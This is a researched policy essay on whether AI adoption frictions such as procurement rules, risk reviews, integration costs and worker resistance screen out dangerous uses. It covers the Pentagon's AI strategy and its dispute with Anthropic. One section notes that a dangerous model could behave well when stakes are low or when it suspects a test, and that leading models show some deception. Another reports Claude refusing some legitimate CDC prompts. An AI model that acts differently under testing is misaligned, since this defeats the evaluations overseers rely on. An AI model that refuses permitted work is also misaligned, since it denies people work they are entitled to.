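The lists are unreliable. Agencies write their own entries and disagree about what to include, and some listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI. Clearer reporting instructions probably explain part of the growth since 2023. The lists also leave out the Pentagon, some intelligence agencies, national security uses and the work of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in 2025.

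The 85% figure is ambiguous too. It measures missing information, so an agency may have tested a system without reporting it. Brookings also counts a safeguard as missing if the agency marked it "in process" on a system already in use. The budget office's April 2025 guidance gave agencies a year to put the safeguards in place, so some of these systems may have been within the deadline. But even if they were, agencies were relying on systems for serious decisions before they could show that the checks were complete.

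If agencies launch higher-risk systems before finishing their risk reviews, the delays that apply to every system slow adoption, but the reviews do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that budgeting and contracting take 24 months for any system, and that a proper risk review adds six months for a fraud detector but nothing for a tool that books meeting rooms. If the agency completes the review, the fraud detector starts six months after the booking tool. If it launches the fraud detector with the review unfinished, both start in month 24. Cutting budgeting and contracting to 12 months and enforcing the review would start the booking tool in month 12 and the fraud detector in month 18. Both would start sooner than they do now, and the six-month gap between them would return.

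Enforcing the review requires expert staff, but of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the government has advertised since 2016, just under 3% mentioned AI skills. Contractors worked on 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies gave details, but a contractor can less easily judge impartially whether a system it built is safe. A shortage of expert staff may therefore slow the review more than the purchases.

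Agencies can also avoid the review by describing a system differently, much as a chatbot company can avoid Illinois's therapy law by marketing its product as self-help. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that systems were not high-impact if their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, called such systems high-impact. Two offices in the Justice Department gave opposite classifications to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Another 175 kept the label under the new definition.

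### The Pentagon's strategy for speed

In January 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove delays of both kinds. A strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Suppliers must enable the department to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, which is to be a "primary procurement criterion". The memo gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services, so that a supplier cannot forbid a use the law allows.

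The memo covers combat as well as office work. One of its seven leading projects develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Another gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. Officials will rank AI projects by speed and impact, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

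Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". His argument is partly about safety, since a soldier with a two-year-old model may get worse advice than one with a new model, and an army that adopts AI more slowly than its enemy may lose people as a result. The memo describes new models as "smarter and more robust every day", although a model that is better on average can still fail in new ways.

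The 30-day rule also addresses a flaw in the purchasing process. If a security assessment covers a system only as it stands on one day, and every major change requires a new one, frequent updates can leave an agency permanently behind. Under the memo's remedy, offices would accept one another's authorisations more readily, which saves time without necessarily lowering the standard.

Critics object that the strategy removed oversight along with the paperwork. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the document doesn't mention ethical use and treats the idea of responsible AI with suspicion. It argues that under the "any lawful use" terms, AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general, not a higher standard of human control. The strategy didn't rescind the department's earlier preference for human control, so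 commanders may interpret that preference differently or ignore it. Defense One also reports that Hegseth announced the same week that Pentagon networks, including classified ones, would have access to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, despite its record of creating sexually explicit images of children.

The critics' case is strongest on testing. The memo lists test and evaluation as a "blocker" alongside hiring and contracting. Waiving a hiring rule could bring in testers as well as developers, but waiving a test removes one of the few chances to discover that a system is dangerous. Statutes limit the board's power, since Congress requires operational testing for the largest weapons programmes. For a planning agent bought as a commercial service, though, little may require testing beyond departmental policy, which the board can waive. The memo shows that the board has this power, but not that it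 has used it to skip safety tests.

The contract terms may also change what companies build. In its advice to contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight expects the terms to conflict with common commercial safeguards and suggests that suppliers may need separate products for military and civilian customers. Separate products can be reasonable, because commercial safeguards can be perverse and block beneficial work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

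### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the company's bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written with AI-enabled surveillance in mind. Its terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyze foreign intelligence.

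This friction was highly selective on paper, because it applied to two dangerous uses and almost nothing else, but it was weak in practice. The court found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used its model. A single supplier's refusal also delays a use only until the buyer switches to another supplier, and the department had alternatives. At a meeting in February, Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. By May the department had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*.

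The term "autonomous weapon" is also hard to apply. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement about what it means. A company that forbids such weapons therefore has to define them in the contract or let the Pentagon decide how much human involvement is enough.

When Anthropic refused to yield, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He used two laws, and the courts have split over them.

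On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on one of the laws. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and noted that the government now conceded Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

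On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised. He was concerned that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly during military operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

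Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of OpenAI and Google had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

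Both sides accept that Claude is unpredictable. Anthropic regards this as a reason to keep the model away from autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and another judge suggested it was a reason to distrust the supplier. But other companies' models are black boxes too, so unpredictability alone cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. Anthropic differed from the other companies in insisting on limits, which led the government to distrust it.

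The Pentagon's supporters argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight wars. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the department and decline its business, but says Lin's ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic replies that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The company says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business. If that is roughly right, other suppliers have a strong reason not to restrict dangerous uses, whichever side wins in court.

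### The June directive on national security

On 5 June 2026, the White House made much of the Pentagon's position general policy. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI and bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. They must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the government depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

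This requirement prevents a supplier from switching off a system during a military operation, which limits private companies' power over the state. It could also slow a protective use. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model would need government approval before making a major change, and the agency would keep using the flawed version until then.

The directive calls for more testing as well as more speed. It asks for rigorous evaluation, gives agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and provides for a national security test range if Congress funds it. It also sets a 90-day deadline, in early September, for updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

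Commentators disagree about which half of the directive will matter. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the directive pays only lip service to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts it among signs that the administration has become more careful. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, both former national security officials, assess it separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy but doubts that this White House will respect the checks that accountability requires. Nguyen welcomes the combination of speed and safeguards, and argues that Congress should set the limits on use, because neither a company nor the executive should decide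 alone what counts as lawful surveillance.

### Forethought's case against slow government

Slow purchasing may be dangerous in itself. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that a government that adopts AI much more slowly than companies will be unable to respond to the risks AI creates. An AI company can use its newest model the day it is ready, while the officials who are supposed to oversee it may still be waiting for a budget. Vaintrob imagines the standards agency NIST rapidly testing new AI systems, export officials automatically monitoring compliance, and the cybersecurity agency CISA continuously searching for vulnerabilities. Slow purchasing affects government cyber defenders too.

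Vaintrob expects the gap to grow. Early adopters gain money and experience that make further adoption easier, and a constant delay matters more as AI improves faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's AI does 1 unit of useful work in year 0 and doubles its output every year, while the government is always two years behind. In year 2 the company's AI does 4 units and the government's does 1, a gap of 3. In year 4 they do 16 and 4, a gap of 12. The ratio stays at four to one, so whether the government is worse off depends on the task. A regulator that must check every action of a company's agents is worse off as the gap grows, but one that only inspects a fixed-size sample of actions may not be.

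Vaintrob's other main worry is rushed adoption. Agencies that adopt AI gradually have time to train staff, test systems and build safeguards. If an agency waits until a crisis, it may have to install far more powerful systems in a hurry, with few in-house experts and little bargaining power over suppliers. A procurement delay that looks protective now could therefore lead to more dangerous use later. Vaintrob proposes preparing teams of AI experts that the government could borrow in an emergency.

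There is no direct test of this prediction, and the Pentagon is an awkward example for it. Its January strategy has many features of a rush, including waivers and short deadlines. But the Pentagon was already the government's heaviest AI buyer, with 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts by Vaintrob's own figures. Early adoption did not prevent the later pressure for speed. Vaintrob allows for this, warning that steady adoption could make officials want more automation than they can safely handle.

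Faster adoption could also make the government dependent on the companies it is meant to regulate. An agency that cannot function without one company's model will find it hard to fine that company or order it to withdraw the model. Nguyen observes that national security agencies already rely on AI infrastructure they do not own and could not easily abandon. Buying from several suppliers makes it easier to leave any one of them, but it doesn't help much if they all share an interest in weak rules.

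AI could also concentrate power inside the government. A president whose agencies have capable AI gains an advantage over a legislature and courts that do not, and whoever controls the systems may be able to influence what they do in ways that are hard to detect or reverse. Civil servants can refuse an unlawful order or leak it to the press, and replacing them with obedient software would remove that check. Vaintrob acknowledges several of these dangers and adds that other countries may speed up adoption in response to America's.

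Vaintrob recommends removing only some barriers. The essay proposes faster purchasing of systems the government has already vetted, authorisations that carry over between agencies, and clearer lines between low-risk and high-risk uses, with priority for the strongest safeguards. This would shorten the uniform delays and keep the selective ones, whereas the Pentagon's board can waive both. The approach works only if agencies complete the high-risk checks, and the Brookings figures suggest that many have not.

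### Surveillance and public services

Purchasing rules can slow beneficial uses of AI more than dangerous ones if governments buy surveillance tools faster than tools for public services. The best evidence that demand for surveillance AI can rise quickly comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched government contracts with records of local unrest and found that authorities bought more facial-recognition AI within months of unrest in their area.

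The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Protests are more common in good weather, and the economists found that the same weather led to less unrest where the authorities had bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including for commercial customers, so government demand for surveillance also sped up AI development. In related work, the economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly at times of unrest.

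This research shows that unrest can lead to quick purchases, but it doesn't compare how long officials wait for approval of surveillance systems and hospital systems. China's local police also face different purchasing rules, courts and press from those an American agency faces. Still, one reason for the speed could apply elsewhere, which is that surveillance systems may attract fewer of the complaints that slow an agency down. A person whose face the police scanned may never know, while a person wrongly refused a benefit finds out and can often appeal.

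American data do not show a clear preference for surveillance. In the 2025 inventories, the Justice Department reported 170 uses that support law enforcement and the Department of Homeland Security reported 86, a total of 256. The health department and the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 255 uses in health and medical services, and the Social Security Administration reported 17 in benefits and service delivery. These counts cover only selected agencies and do not show how long each purchase took. They also omit military and intelligence surveillance, which may be the largest part.

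Some purchases serve both purposes. Facial recognition at American airports has helped reduce waiting times, but it also lets the government identify travellers. According to Brookings, travellers still have trouble finding out how to opt out. Systems that deliver public services can also do great harm. Brookings cites failures in the Netherlands and Australia. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal contributed to the fall of the government.

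## Integration cost and organisational trust

An organisation that has bought an AI system still has to make it work. An insurer, for example, might have AI draft claims letters for a clerk to read before sending, or let it decide and pay claims itself. Both uses may run on the same model, but the second gives the AI far more authority, meaning access to data and the power to act without asking. Integration is selective if it costs more because of that authority, but a delay caused by the extra cost of working with the insurer's old software has little to do with danger.

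### Six parts of the cost

| Part | AI drafts letters | AI pays claims | Rises with authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Facts of one claim | All customers' files and bank details | Yes |
| Links to old software | Few or none | Connection to the payment system | Partly |
| Workflow redesign | Clerks edit instead of writing | New procedures for disputes and odd cases | Partly |
| Staff training | Every clerk | A small team of supervisors | Rarely |
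| Security review | Could letters leak data? | Could an intruder divert payments? | Yes |
| Checking output | A clerk reads every letter | Audits, payment limits, a way to reverse errors | It should |

Permission to use sensitive data is harder to get when the AI needs more of it, but every use requires data in decent condition. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten papers on why organisations adopt AI. All ten mentioned poor or missing data, and five mentioned a lack of data governance and regulation. Bad records delay a cancer screening tool as much as a tool for denying claims, and so does an old database that can't exchange data with newer programs. The cost of training staff depends mostly on how many people need it.

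Giving an AI more authority often means checking it less. The insurer saves its clerks' time by letting payments go out unread. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that requiring human approval for every action removes much of the benefit of automation. The reviewer then tends to approve actions without scrutiny, or a less safe competitor wins.

The parts of integration that grow with an AI's authority are also the easiest to skip. The insurer has to connect the AI to the payment system to pay claims, but the AI will run just as well without a security review. IBM studied 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches up to February 2026. Only 38% required the IT department's approval before deploying AI, down from 45% a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Only 40% used access controls on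 AI models and data (IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026)). Breached organisations may be more careless than most, but Choi's *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) cites a separate industry survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. American agencies do something similar when they launch high-impact systems before finishing their risk reviews.

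### Proving a system in minor tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor make the main case for treating slow integration as a safeguard. They argue that AI spreads slowly in consequential tasks because mistakes there can do serious harm, which limits how fast anyone can learn by trial and error. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road to collect data. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

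The argument is strongest as a claim about self-interest. An organisation doesn't have to care about public safety to want proof that a system works before relying on it. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. Companies that skip such checks tend to suffer commercially. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety is why Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, and why Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. But the evidence covers only a handful of companies, and Tesla, which they also describe as aggressive, remained in the market despite lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

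If they are right, integration holds back dangerous systems more than safe ones without a regulator having to design it that way, because dangerous systems tend to be unreliable and organisations never give unreliable systems the authority to do much damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of why caution is justified is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A prediction is useful only before the doctor suspects sepsis, when the record contains no such prescription, so the model lacked one of its most informative inputs when hospitals needed it. It missed most cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such errors are hard to catch in a complex model with many inputs, whereas an older model with a few hand-picked ones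 is easier to inspect. This helps to explain why organisations keep using old methods for serious decisions.

But the case also counts against the filter. The tool had passed Epic's internal tests, and hospitals used it in patient care before they learned how badly it performed. One reason may be that Epic also sells the records software many hospitals run, so the tool needed less integration than an outsider's product would have. A supplier whose software an organisation already uses can bypass many of the delays that would otherwise give people time to find a fault.

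### Where the filter fails

A trial in minor tasks works only if behaviour there predicts behaviour in major ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a system would abuse serious authority, and that such a system would also misbehave in 5% of minor tasks. After 100 minor tasks without a problem, the chance that the system is dangerous falls below 0.1%. But if a dangerous system would behave well whenever the stakes are low or it suspects a test, the 100 tasks provide no information and the chance is still 10%. This is a practical concern because recent models can increasingly tell tests from real use.

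Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception but regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and add further defences around the system. These are reasonable replies, but they rely on technical safety research rather than organisational caution. An insurer that has watched its claims assistant behave well for six months still can't examine the model's internals, so it would have to trust somebody who can.

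The filter also depends on the adopter bearing the cost of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, citing social media. Recommendation algorithms spread quickly, even though critics blame them for serious social harms, because those harms are hard to attribute to a product and the platforms do not pay for them. Companies in industries from steamboats to meatpacking competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. So the filter is partly a result of liability and regulation, and where those are weak, an organisation may learn only that the system is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI, which includes some of the most dangerous uses, from their analysis of arms races.

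A third difficulty is that AI can now do much of the integration itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect integration to stay slow because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each has to learn for itself how to use AI. That probably still holds for judging unusual insurance claims, but less so for connecting two pieces of software. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that agents make small tools nearly free to build. An agent can install packages, write and schedule scripts, and connect itself to other services, all with its user's privileges. They cite press reports of a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost one in three respondents said their employer had decided against buying software because coding agents could build the same thing in-house.

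Faster integration could make the remaining friction more selective. If agents cut the insurer's software work from nine months to one but a three-month security review remains, most of the delay depends on how much authority the AI gets. But if the insurer skips the review, nothing holds back the version that pays claims. The nine months of software work may also have had an unintended benefit by giving staff time to notice faults nobody had planned to look for.

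### Better AI, less deployment

Choi models a firm whose AI needs more authority as it becomes more capable. Write x for how widely the firm deploys AI, s for its security spending, k for the AI's capability, r for the firm's readiness to use it, and b for the severity of a security breach. The firm's profit is:

profit = (k + r)x − x²/2 − [x/(x + s)] × bkx − s

The first term is the gain in productivity and the second is the rising cost of reorganising work around AI. The fraction in brackets is the chance of a breach, which grows with deployment and falls with security spending. The damage, bkx, grows with capability because Choi assumes that more capable systems get wider access. If bk is above 1, security spending is worthwhile, and the firm's best level of deployment is:

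x = k + r + 1 − 2√(bk)

More capability increases the gain from AI by k but also increases the security burden. As long as k is smaller than b, the burden grows faster, so a better AI leads the firm to deploy less of it. Choi calls this a deployment paradox. The table shows the firm's preferred deployment when r is 2, with b scaled from the average cost of breaches in each industry. (At the lowest capability level, bk is at most 1 and the firm spends nothing on AI security, so a slightly different formula applies.)

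| Capability | Retail (b = 0.71) | Health care (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 1.68 |

In the theoretical model, retailers deploy more AI as it improves. Health care firms deploy a third less as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then start to deploy more as the productivity gain dominates. These figures illustrate the model's formula and don't estimate real deployment. No dataset records how much authority firms give AI as it becomes more capable.

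The paradox disappears if a firm can give a more capable system only the data and powers each task requires, because capability then no longer increases the damage. It also disappears if b is 1 or less. In Choi's model, attackers do not respond to the firm's choices, AI does not help the firm defend itself, and there are no competitors. With competitors, a firm might deploy the better system even when this lowers its profits.

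If the assumptions hold, this friction is selective among firms that bear their own losses. It is strongest where a breach would do the most damage, and it weakens as a firm improves its controls, as it should. But firms respond only to their own losses. In Choi's illustration for financial services, a breach harms outsiders as much as the firm. At capability 2, the firm chooses deployment of 1.84, while a regulator who could control deployment but not security spending would choose 0.26. A firm that bore none of the loss would choose 4, the same as if breaches did not matter.

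The same friction can also delay protective uses. An AI that finds and repairs faults across a hospital's network needs access to almost every machine. If a cautious hospital judges danger only by how much access a tool needs, it will rank this AI as more dangerous than one that writes advertisements, which needs almost no access, and may adopt the repair tool last.

### Installed but only partly used

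The firm in Choi's model makes one decision, but in practice an organisation can buy AI that its staff don't use. Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, some of them researchers who work closely with practitioners. The reasons they gave for not using AI included doubts about its reliability and fear of the consequences of a mistake. One participant from the legal field complained that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but not a risk score.

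However, trust did not always depend on reliability. Several participants were more positive about chatbots than about tools that give a single recommendation, because chatbots allow back-and-forth discussion. Attitudes also improved with exposure and when the organisation supported the tool. A chatbot that explains itself pleasantly isn't necessarily more accurate, so staff may come to trust a system for reasons unrelated to its safety. The study included sixteen interviews, which is too few to show how common this is.

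Even staff who like a system may use only the convenient part of it. Ercole (2026) models this in *The partial adoption trap* using AI scribes, which write up doctors' consultations. A scribe immediately saves each doctor time on notes. But to reduce waiting times, the clinic also has to change its appointments, bookings and staffing, which one doctor can't do alone.

Suppose, in invented units, that a doctor who uses the scribe only for notes gains 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. A doctor who reorganises her work around it gains 1 directly but loses 4 to disruption, so she is 3 worse off if her colleagues carry on as before. If enough of them reorganise too, she also gains 8 as her share of the improvement, for a net gain of 5. Everyone would be better off if all the doctors reorganised, but nobody wants to go first. In Ercole's model, doctors copy the colleagues who are doing best,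 so the clinic ends up using the scribe only for notes unless the number who reorganise passes a tipping point.

The outcome also depends on whether doctors trust the hospital. If it promised each of them 8 but kept half, reorganising would bring a net gain of only 1, and doctors would go back to using the scribe just for notes. Ercole shows that the hospital is more tempted to break its promise when the gain is larger. Social pressure also discourages reorganising, since the few doctors who do it are out of step with their colleagues.

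Ercole concludes that the most valuable systems are the most likely to stall. This depends heavily on the model's assumptions that the most valuable systems are those that change a whole care pathway, and that these cost more to adopt, need more participants and give each doctor a smaller share of the benefit. In the model, a larger total benefit by itself makes full adoption easier. The result is theoretical, and Ercole has not fitted it to data. Researchers could test it by checking whether hospitals use valuable systems less deeply than simple ones, even when both count as adopted.

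This friction depends on how many people must change how they work at the same time, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the use is. It might stall a hospital-wide system for detecting infections as well as one for rationing care. An employee who pastes patients' records into a chatbot needs nobody's cooperation, so the friction perversely slows the protective system but not this kind of misuse.

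### Unapproved AI at work

Some employees use AI at work before their employer has finished integrating it. Unapproved use is commonly called shadow AI. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. A smaller study covered by Fortune (2025) found that 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI models, while employees at over 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work.

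People who hide their AI use may also hide it from surveys, so data from work devices are probably better. The telecoms company Verizon's 2026 breach report found that 67% of users reached AI services on work devices through non-corporate accounts, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). This is the best recent measurement, but employers may allow some of those accounts, and the data end in October 2025 (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026)).

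The summary at the top of Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that use of unapproved AI tripled to 45% of employees. But the full report, as quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider, describes the 45% as regular users of AI, "authorized or not", so the share who regularly use unapproved AI is probably lower.

Whether delaying approved AI tools reduces risk depends on how many people use unapproved ones instead and how much more dangerous those are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approved user causes an expected loss of $100 a year and an unapproved user $250. A company that withholds the approved tool from 1,000 employees reduces its expected losses only if fewer than 400 of them use an unapproved one instead. Nobody seems to have measured the real ratio between the two losses, and it varies with the tool.

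If employees use an ordinary chatbot while they wait for the official system, the delay may well reduce the risk of accidents. The chatbot sees only what they paste into it and cannot pay a claim or delete a file, so it may be less dangerous than the system the company is holding back. The main danger is leaks. In Verizon's data, employees submitted company source code to outside AI models more often than any other type of data. Staff also use AI for more than drafting. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which concerns critical infrastructure, lists operational decision support among the reported uses and notes that personal accounts make it harder for an organisation to see and audit what happened.

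Agents make avoidance more dangerous because they can act with all of an employee's privileges. They are also hard to find. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tested it on 12 artificial agents. It detected every agent in most runs, but a single scan caught an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time. When the detector finds an agent, it notifies the employee but doesn't block the agent. A ban may not help much, because in a model of workplace AI policy that Canale and Soulis cite, prohibition left the risk close to what it was under baseline policies.

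It isn't yet clear from breach data whether the friction lowers risk or hides it. In IBM's 2026 study, the share of security incidents involving unapproved AI more than doubled in a year to 43%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But AI use also grew quickly, so each unapproved use may be no riskier than before. The study also covers only breached organisations and can't count the accidents that delays prevented. It seems reasonable to conclude that slow official adoption reduced some risks while employees used chatbots, but hides more risk as they switch to agents.

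Employers could reduce unapproved AI use by offering approved tools sooner for work that gives the AI little authority to act. In a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations, between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* links this to employers that provide neither tools nor training. The survey doesn't prove that approved tools would stop the practice, but an employee with a good official chatbot has less reason to open a personal account. The insurer could release the version that drafts letters now while it continues to review the version that pays claims.

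### Small teams and new firms

A new firm has no old software to connect and no workflows to redesign. Its founders can train themselves and build their processes around AI from the start, and if there are only three of them, they can quickly agree to give it access to everything. Attackers and AI companies often have similarly little to integrate.

Low integration cost makes fast adoption possible, but not universal. In the US Census Bureau's 2026 figures, larger firms use AI more than small ones, probably because many small firms are cafés or builders with little use for it. There seem to be no good data on how much authority new firms give their AI. The concern is therefore about a minority of small technical teams, whose numbers may grow as agents make software cheaper to build.

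Start-ups with few assets also have less incentive to be cautious. In Choi's model, a firm is cautious because a breach would be costly to it, but these start-ups can lose only what they have. The friction is therefore weakest among the firms that liability also deters least. The damage such a firm can do depends on its customers. If it sells a claims assistant to insurers, each insurer may review the firm's security before granting access to customers' files. If it sells an agent directly to the public, each user decides alone how much access to give the agent, often by clicking a button during installation.

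## Resistance from workers and the public

An organisation that has bought an AI system and connected it to its software still needs people willing to work with the system. Workers can delay its use by winning a contract that bars automation, striking, or lobbying for laws that keep a human on the job. They can also quietly ignore the system, or refuse to build or operate it. Members of the public can decline to use it, or vote against the data centres it runs in.

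Where workers resist depends largely on whose jobs are at risk and how much disruption those people can cause. Dockworkers can close every large port on the American east coast, so shipping companies have to bargain with them. Freelance translators may have more to fear from AI, but they would cause little disruption by stopping work for a week. A tool for writing phishing emails threatens no organised group's jobs, so no union will negotiate over it. Any match between worker resistance and danger is therefore a coincidence, as when the workers who could lose their jobs also keep other people safe.

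### Dockworkers and port automation

In October 2024, 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days. Fortune (2025) reports that they returned to work after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, on condition that the two sides also settled their dispute over automation by mid-January. The resulting contract, published by the employers' alliance USMX, covers ports from Maine to Texas until 30 September 2030. It bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, as well as terminals and equipment that are fully automated, or "devoid of human interaction". It also bars employers from using AI for clerical work, such as recording which containers have arrived.

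An employer that wants to buy other new technology must first negotiate staffing with the local union. They have 120 days to agree, and national officials then have up to 30 days to approve the deal. If there is no deal, a national committee has 30 days to settle the matter and another 30 to send it to arbitration, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the hearing. An agreed purchase can wait 150 days, and a disputed one 210 days plus the length of the hearing. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day.

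Minor technology that doesn't change anyone's job can skip the procedure if both sides consent, so the test is the technology's effect on jobs rather than its danger. Employers do have to describe a machine's effects on safety, and a demonstration of up to about 30 days may expose faults. But the contract would prohibit a remotely operated ship-to-shore crane however good its accident record. The clerical ban might also block software that spots mislabelled dangerous cargo, if an arbitrator decided that this was clerical work. The contract does exempt cybersecurity updates from the clerks' review, so it shouldn't delay patches.

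The dockworkers' contract delays full automation until at least October 2030. The previous contract, which expired in 2024, had a similar ban, according to S&P Global (2023). Nobody knows how many terminals would have automated without these bans. Partial automation continues, although the union had vowed to reject that too, according to The Maritime Executive. Employers agreed to add one job for each semi-automated crane, and the Port of Virginia still plans to add 36 of these cranes to its existing 116, ZNetwork reports.

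The union offered little safety argument to test. When its president, Harold Daggett, argued against automation in 2023, he showed a video claiming that it had eliminated the jobs of some 600 dockworkers in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

### Actors and writers

Hollywood's writers and actors both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The writers' strike ended after 148 days with a contract that barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. Studios also had to tell writers when material they received came from AI. Writers could still use AI if the studio agreed.

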